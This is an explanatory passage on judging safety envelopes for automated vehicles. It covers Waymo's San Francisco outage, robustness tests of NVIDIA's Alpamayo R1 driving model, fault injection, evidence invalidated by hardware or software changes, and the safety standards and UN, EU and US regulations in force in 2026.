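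Waymo (2026) told the Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, including stops with other causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The company knows of two cars that emergency workers had to move.

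The San Francisco power outage made many Waymo cars ask remote staff for confirmation at the same time, although no sensor had failed. Waiting for a person to confirm is a cautious fallback for a single car, but hundreds of cars relied on the same staff, so the fallback itself suffered a common-cause failure. Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for them. Waymo has since added alerts for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars there ask less often.

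California's new rules require autonomous vehicle operators to report system failures and immobilised vehicles, answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and give those workers access to a manual override, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and operators then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave.

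The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also limit the size of an operator's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives. According to the State Assembly, the DMV could formally only suspend or revoke a permit during the problems with Cruise in August 2023, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

Both Waymo and the DMV have since restricted where the cars may drive. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company paused its freeway routes in several markets in May 2026 to improve how its software handles construction zones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, after three of them entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another incident involved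 highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then restricted its freeway service in other markets too, but continued service on other roads.

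## Judging a claimed envelope

An engineer working on the example car might hand a reviewer a claim like this fictional one:

> In dry weather and light fog, at speeds up to 15 m/s, the computed set contained the true gap to the vehicle ahead in 99.98% of 50,000 test frames. The error bounds are 0.2 m for the lidar, 0.5 m for the radar and 1.5 m for the stereo camera. The system tolerates the failure of any one sensor. If the sensors disagree, the car makes a safe stop.

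The reviewer can work through six questions in order.

| Question | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|
| What is claimed? | A coverage figure without the sizes of the sets |
| Which assumptions carry the claim? | A fault limit that ignores weather and shared parts |
| What evidence supports each assumption? | Bounds tuned on the test data |
| What detects a broken assumption? | A monitor that notices only silent sensors |
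| How soon? | An average delay, or a delay counted from the alarm instead of the fault |
| What does the vehicle do then? | A stop that needs the sensor that has just failed |

### Applying the questions

The set did not contain the true gap in ten frames. This count means little without the widths of the sets, because a set from 0 to 200 m would have contained the gap in every frame. The lidar-inertial system described earlier also reached full coverage, but its sets were too wide to keep a car in its lane. The reviewer should also ask how many drives contained a miss, because all ten could come from one bad second or from ten separate drives.

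"Light fog" should be defined by a number, such as the greatest distance at which the lidar detects a dark obstacle. "Speeds up to 15 m/s" should refer to closing speed, because the lidar's bound depends on it. The claim covers only vehicles that the car has detected.

**Which assumptions does the claim depend on?** The engineer lists the error bounds and a fault limit of one, but leaves out the starting set and the motion model. The camera's 1.5 m error bound holds only up to about 40 m. The fault limit is the most serious problem, because the claim allows fog, which can make the lidar and the camera wrong at the same time.

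**What evidence supports each one?** The reviewer should ask when the engineer fixed the bounds. If the engineer widened the lidar's bound until nearly all 50,000 frames passed, the 99.98% reflects that tuning and is little help in predicting the next drive. A fair test uses drives recorded after the bounds were final. Even no misses in 50,000 independent frames would be modest evidence, since by the rule of three the true rate could still be about two misses an hour. For the fault limit, the evidence needed is instead a list of everything the sensors share, including clocks, power, calibration, software and weather.

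**What detects a failure, and how soon?** The car detects failures by comparing its sensors, but the engineer doesn't state the smallest fault this is certain to catch. For the lidar drift described earlier, that fault is 1.4 m, which the drift reaches after 70 minutes. The engineer could reply that the delay is acceptable because the fault limit covers one drifting sensor, which is a good answer if nothing else fails in the meantime. If the radar and the camera each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, the chance that at least one fails within those 70 minutes is about 0.2%.

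When two sensors disagree, the vehicle can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong, so it has to be able to stop whichever one it is. The engineer should show that the vehicle can detect the fault, choose a manoeuvre and stop, all within the time budget and using only the remaining sensors.

After this review, the engineer might submit a narrower claim:

> The computed set contains the true gap to a stopped vehicle in clear daylight, when the car has detected the vehicle no more than 40 m ahead and the closing speed is at most 15.2 m/s. This assumes that the starting set and motion model are correct and that at most one sensor exceeds its bound. The set is at most 3.0 m wide. A lidar bias of up to 1.4 m may go undetected. If the lidar and radar disagree, the car slows to 12 m/s and drives to the nearest parking place.

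It promises much less, and the reviewer can check each part of it.

### Three kinds of envelope

The narrower claim is a **proved** envelope. If its assumptions hold, so does the guarantee, even for errors that nobody has tested.

A **statistically supported** envelope gives a probability that applies to new drives in the same conditions as the test drives. Conformal prediction on whole runs is one method that gives such a probability.

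A **measured** envelope describes how a system performed in the conditions tested. It gives no probability for new drives and no guarantee for conditions between those tested. It may still be all a carmaker can get for a large driving model. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, point out that such models don't output calibrated uncertainty, and that a company using another firm's model may be unable to retrain it or inspect its parameters.

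### A measured envelope from NVIDIA

In June 2026, Priyadershi and Frtunikj of the chip maker NVIDIA published their tests of Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The model turns camera images into a planned path of 64 points and a short written explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

They ran the model on 1,996 clips of real driving, first unaltered and then with each of eight disturbances: random pixel noise at four strengths (standard deviation σ = 10, 30, 50 and 70), darkening, brightening, and artificial fog at two densities. This gave 15,968 disturbed clips.

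For each manoeuvre, the noise limit is the highest σ at which the model's average path error stays less than 15% above its error on the unaltered clips. Over all clips, the limit was σ = 50.

The researchers measured severity separately. The disturbance changed the written explanation in 34% of the pairs, and in those pairs the planned path moved 5.3 times as far on average as in the others. They sorted these path changes into six bands by size and called the top two high-severity. The last column of the table converts their figures into a share of all pairs, counting only severe errors that came with a changed explanation.

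| Manoeuvre | Clips | Noise limit (95% interval) | Severe, if the explanation changed | Severe, of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 (30 to 70) | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Keeping lane | 213 | 50 (10 to 70) | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30 to 70) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 (30 to 70) | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 (50 to 70) | 6.8% | 1.9% |
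| Obeying a stop signal | 302 | 70 (50 to 70) | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 (50 to 70) | 8.8% | 3.1% |

Stop signals and intersections have loose noise limits, but the share of mistakes that are severe is about three to four times as high as for lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that this is because a traffic light is easy to see through noise, but a mistake about it turns "stop" into "go". They suggest that a mistake about a lane marking moves the path only slightly. They conclude that an envelope needs both a noise limit and a severity figure for each manoeuvre.

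The severity result is more convincing than the noise limits, which are less certain than they appear in the table. When the researchers resampled the clips, stop signals kept their limit of 70 in only 56% of resamples, and intersections in 58%. Over all the classified clips, the model's average error at σ = 70 exceeded the permitted value by only 5 mm (2.214 m against 2.209 m). The nudging result comes from only seven clips, and the researchers treat it as a pilot.

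Several features of the study also limit what a reviewer can conclude from it:

- **The limit is based on a mean.** At stop signals, the average error on unaltered clips was 2.47 m, so the permitted rise is 0.37 m. If one clip in 100 gained 30 m of error and the others didn't change, the average would rise by only 0.3 m, and the model would pass.
- **The disturbances are synthetic.** The researchers altered pixels in finished images. They didn't test a dirty lens, a late frame or a bent bracket, and real fog changes with distance and lighting.
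- **All cameras change together.** The results don't show what happens if one camera fails while the others still work, which is the case a fault limit of one is meant to cover.
- **The model doesn't drive.** The study compares planned paths with recorded ones and has no data on collisions or broken traffic rules, so "severe" means a large change in the path.

The noise limit also doesn't cover fog, which affected stop signals and passing most. A carmaker couldn't use a changed explanation as an alarm either, at least in this form, because a car on the road has no undisturbed image to compare with.

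### What fault injection adds to a proof

Fault injection means deliberately putting a fault into a system and recording how it responds. A tester might delete lidar frames, repeat an old one, shift the timestamps or add a growing bias. Zhang and colleagues injected steering and sensor faults into their test-track data.

A proof applies to a mathematical description of the software, whereas fault injection tests the real program on the real computer, including its delays and bugs. If the tester injects the lidar drift used in the earlier calculations, the alarm should go off within 70 minutes. An alarm after 80 minutes would show that a bound is wrong or that the program doesn't do what the proof assumes. An alarm after 35 minutes would be consistent with the 70-minute limit but wouldn't confirm it, because the test used only one sequence of ordinary errors.

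Testing alone can't cover every combination of faults and driving conditions. With five kinds of fault, four sizes of each and three sensors, there are 60 single faults and 1,200 pairs of faults in different sensors, and each could begin at any moment, speed or distance. A proof can cover all the values between the tested ones.

Where the tester inserts the fault also matters. Altering the list of detected objects bypasses the detector, so the test can't show how the detector handles bad data. Mud on the lidar's window tests the whole chain, but it is hard to apply the same way twice. Recordings can show whether an alarm goes off, but testing whether the car stops in time takes a simulator or a test track, because the car in a recording doesn't react.

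Fault injection is already part of vehicle approval in the EU. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, testers feed in signals that imitate a fault in any individual unit and check how the driving system reacts. This could expose a false fault limit, because a fault in one unit, such as a shared clock, can make two sensors wrong.

The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. Testers cover a sensor that monitors the car's path in one test and interrupt a sensor's data connection in another. Both faults are fairly easy to notice. None of the listed tests specifies a slow drift, though the approval authority can ask for additional scenarios.

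### When a change voids the evidence

Evidence collected with one sensor, mount or program may not apply to its replacement, so the carmaker has to show again that the assumptions are true.

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies |
|---|---|
| Replacement lidar of the same model | The calibration of the old unit |
| New lidar model, or firmware that changes its measurements | The lidar's error bound and detection distance |
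| New bracket, bumper or windscreen | The mounting and alignment bounds, and the field of view, of every sensor affected |
| Retrained perception network | All sampled and statistical bounds on its errors |
| New planner | Bounds calibrated on complete drives, and the checks on speed limits and fallback |
| New city or season | Statistical bounds based on drives elsewhere or at other times of year |

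The general error bound can still apply to a replacement lidar of the same model if the original tests covered many units. If a network is retrained, better average accuracy doesn't justify keeping its old bound, because its largest errors may now occur in different places.

The reviewer should check that each test record identifies the sensors, mounts and software versions. If it doesn't, nobody can tell which results still apply after an update.

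The European Commission requires manufacturers to describe where each sensor sits, the materials around it and any critical tolerance on its angle. Manufacturers must report changes to the sensors or their installation options, and these changes then need further assessment. They also need a process for managing wear over the vehicle's life, especially in sensors.

A lighter approach is under discussion for software. In October 2026, the Netherlands submitted a paper to a UN group on AI in vehicles. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the paper proposes regulating AI through the manufacturer's management processes, including change control, so that each model update doesn't need re-approval. For a network with a statistical error bound, this works only if the process requires the manufacturer to recalibrate after each update.

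### Standards

None of the main standards or regulations requires a formal proof that a computed set contains the true state. Most require an argument backed by evidence, and a proof can be part of that argument.

**ISO 21448**, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. The manufacturer must identify the conditions that trigger such hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose their noise limits and severity figures as entries for this standard, but they call their analysis exploratory and note that automotive safety standards don't yet cover models like Alpamayo.

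Another standard, ISO 26262, covers broken sensors. A claim based on computed sets needs both standards, because a wrong reading counts toward the fault limit whether fog or a loose bracket caused it.

**ISO 34503** provides common categories for describing an ODD, such as scenery, environmental conditions and traffic. It can help an engineer replace "light fog" with a measurable condition. But it describes the car's surroundings, so the engineer has to state the required sensor condition separately.

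**UL 4600**, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the product is safe enough. The argument must cover sensor faults, degraded operation and exits from the ODD, but the manufacturer chooses the methods.

### Regulations in late 2026

The first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles were adopted by a UN forum on 24 June 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation that countries can write into their own law. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe both as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and on-road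 monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers how the system should perform when something fails and how manufacturers should define an operational design domain (ODD). *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says that if a system relies on a person to take over and that person doesn't respond, the vehicle has to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

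The EU rules are more specific about leaving the ODD and about faults. The European Commission requires a driving system to recognise the limits of its ODD, including rain, snow, fog and light levels, and to anticipate leaving it. At the boundary, the vehicle has to stop in the safest possible place. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. The example car's gentle stop at 3 m/s² meets this target, but only a severe failure would justify its emergency stop at 6 m/s².

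The system also has to diagnose its own faults and stop if it can no longer drive safely. After a lesser fault, it may continue with reduced capabilities if the manufacturer has stated which faults allow this and what limits then apply. The table of smaller envelopes in the previous section would be one way to state them.

Manufacturers have to show that the vehicle doesn't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. They can support their case with established methods such as fault trees, which trace a hazard back to combinations of failures. The authority reviews the analysis and carries out or witnesses physical tests, which simulation can't replace.

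The valet-parking amendment also lets a car continue after a temporary positioning error makes it appear to have left its ODD, once the car has confirmed that it is still inside. A car that computes the set of its possible positions could confirm this by checking that the whole set lies within the permitted area.

The US has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests for them, and wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The summary published by the Office of Management and Budget calls for objective, practicable and repeatable tests, which are expected to address the areas where the system would be the sole driver. Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific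 Changes* (2026) describes a separate proposal in October that concerns equipment.

The new global regulation could also influence US rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the underlying agreement are expected to start bringing some or all of such a regulation into national law. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing. In the meantime, NHTSA can investigate suspected defects in vehicles already on the road, as it is doing in EA26002.
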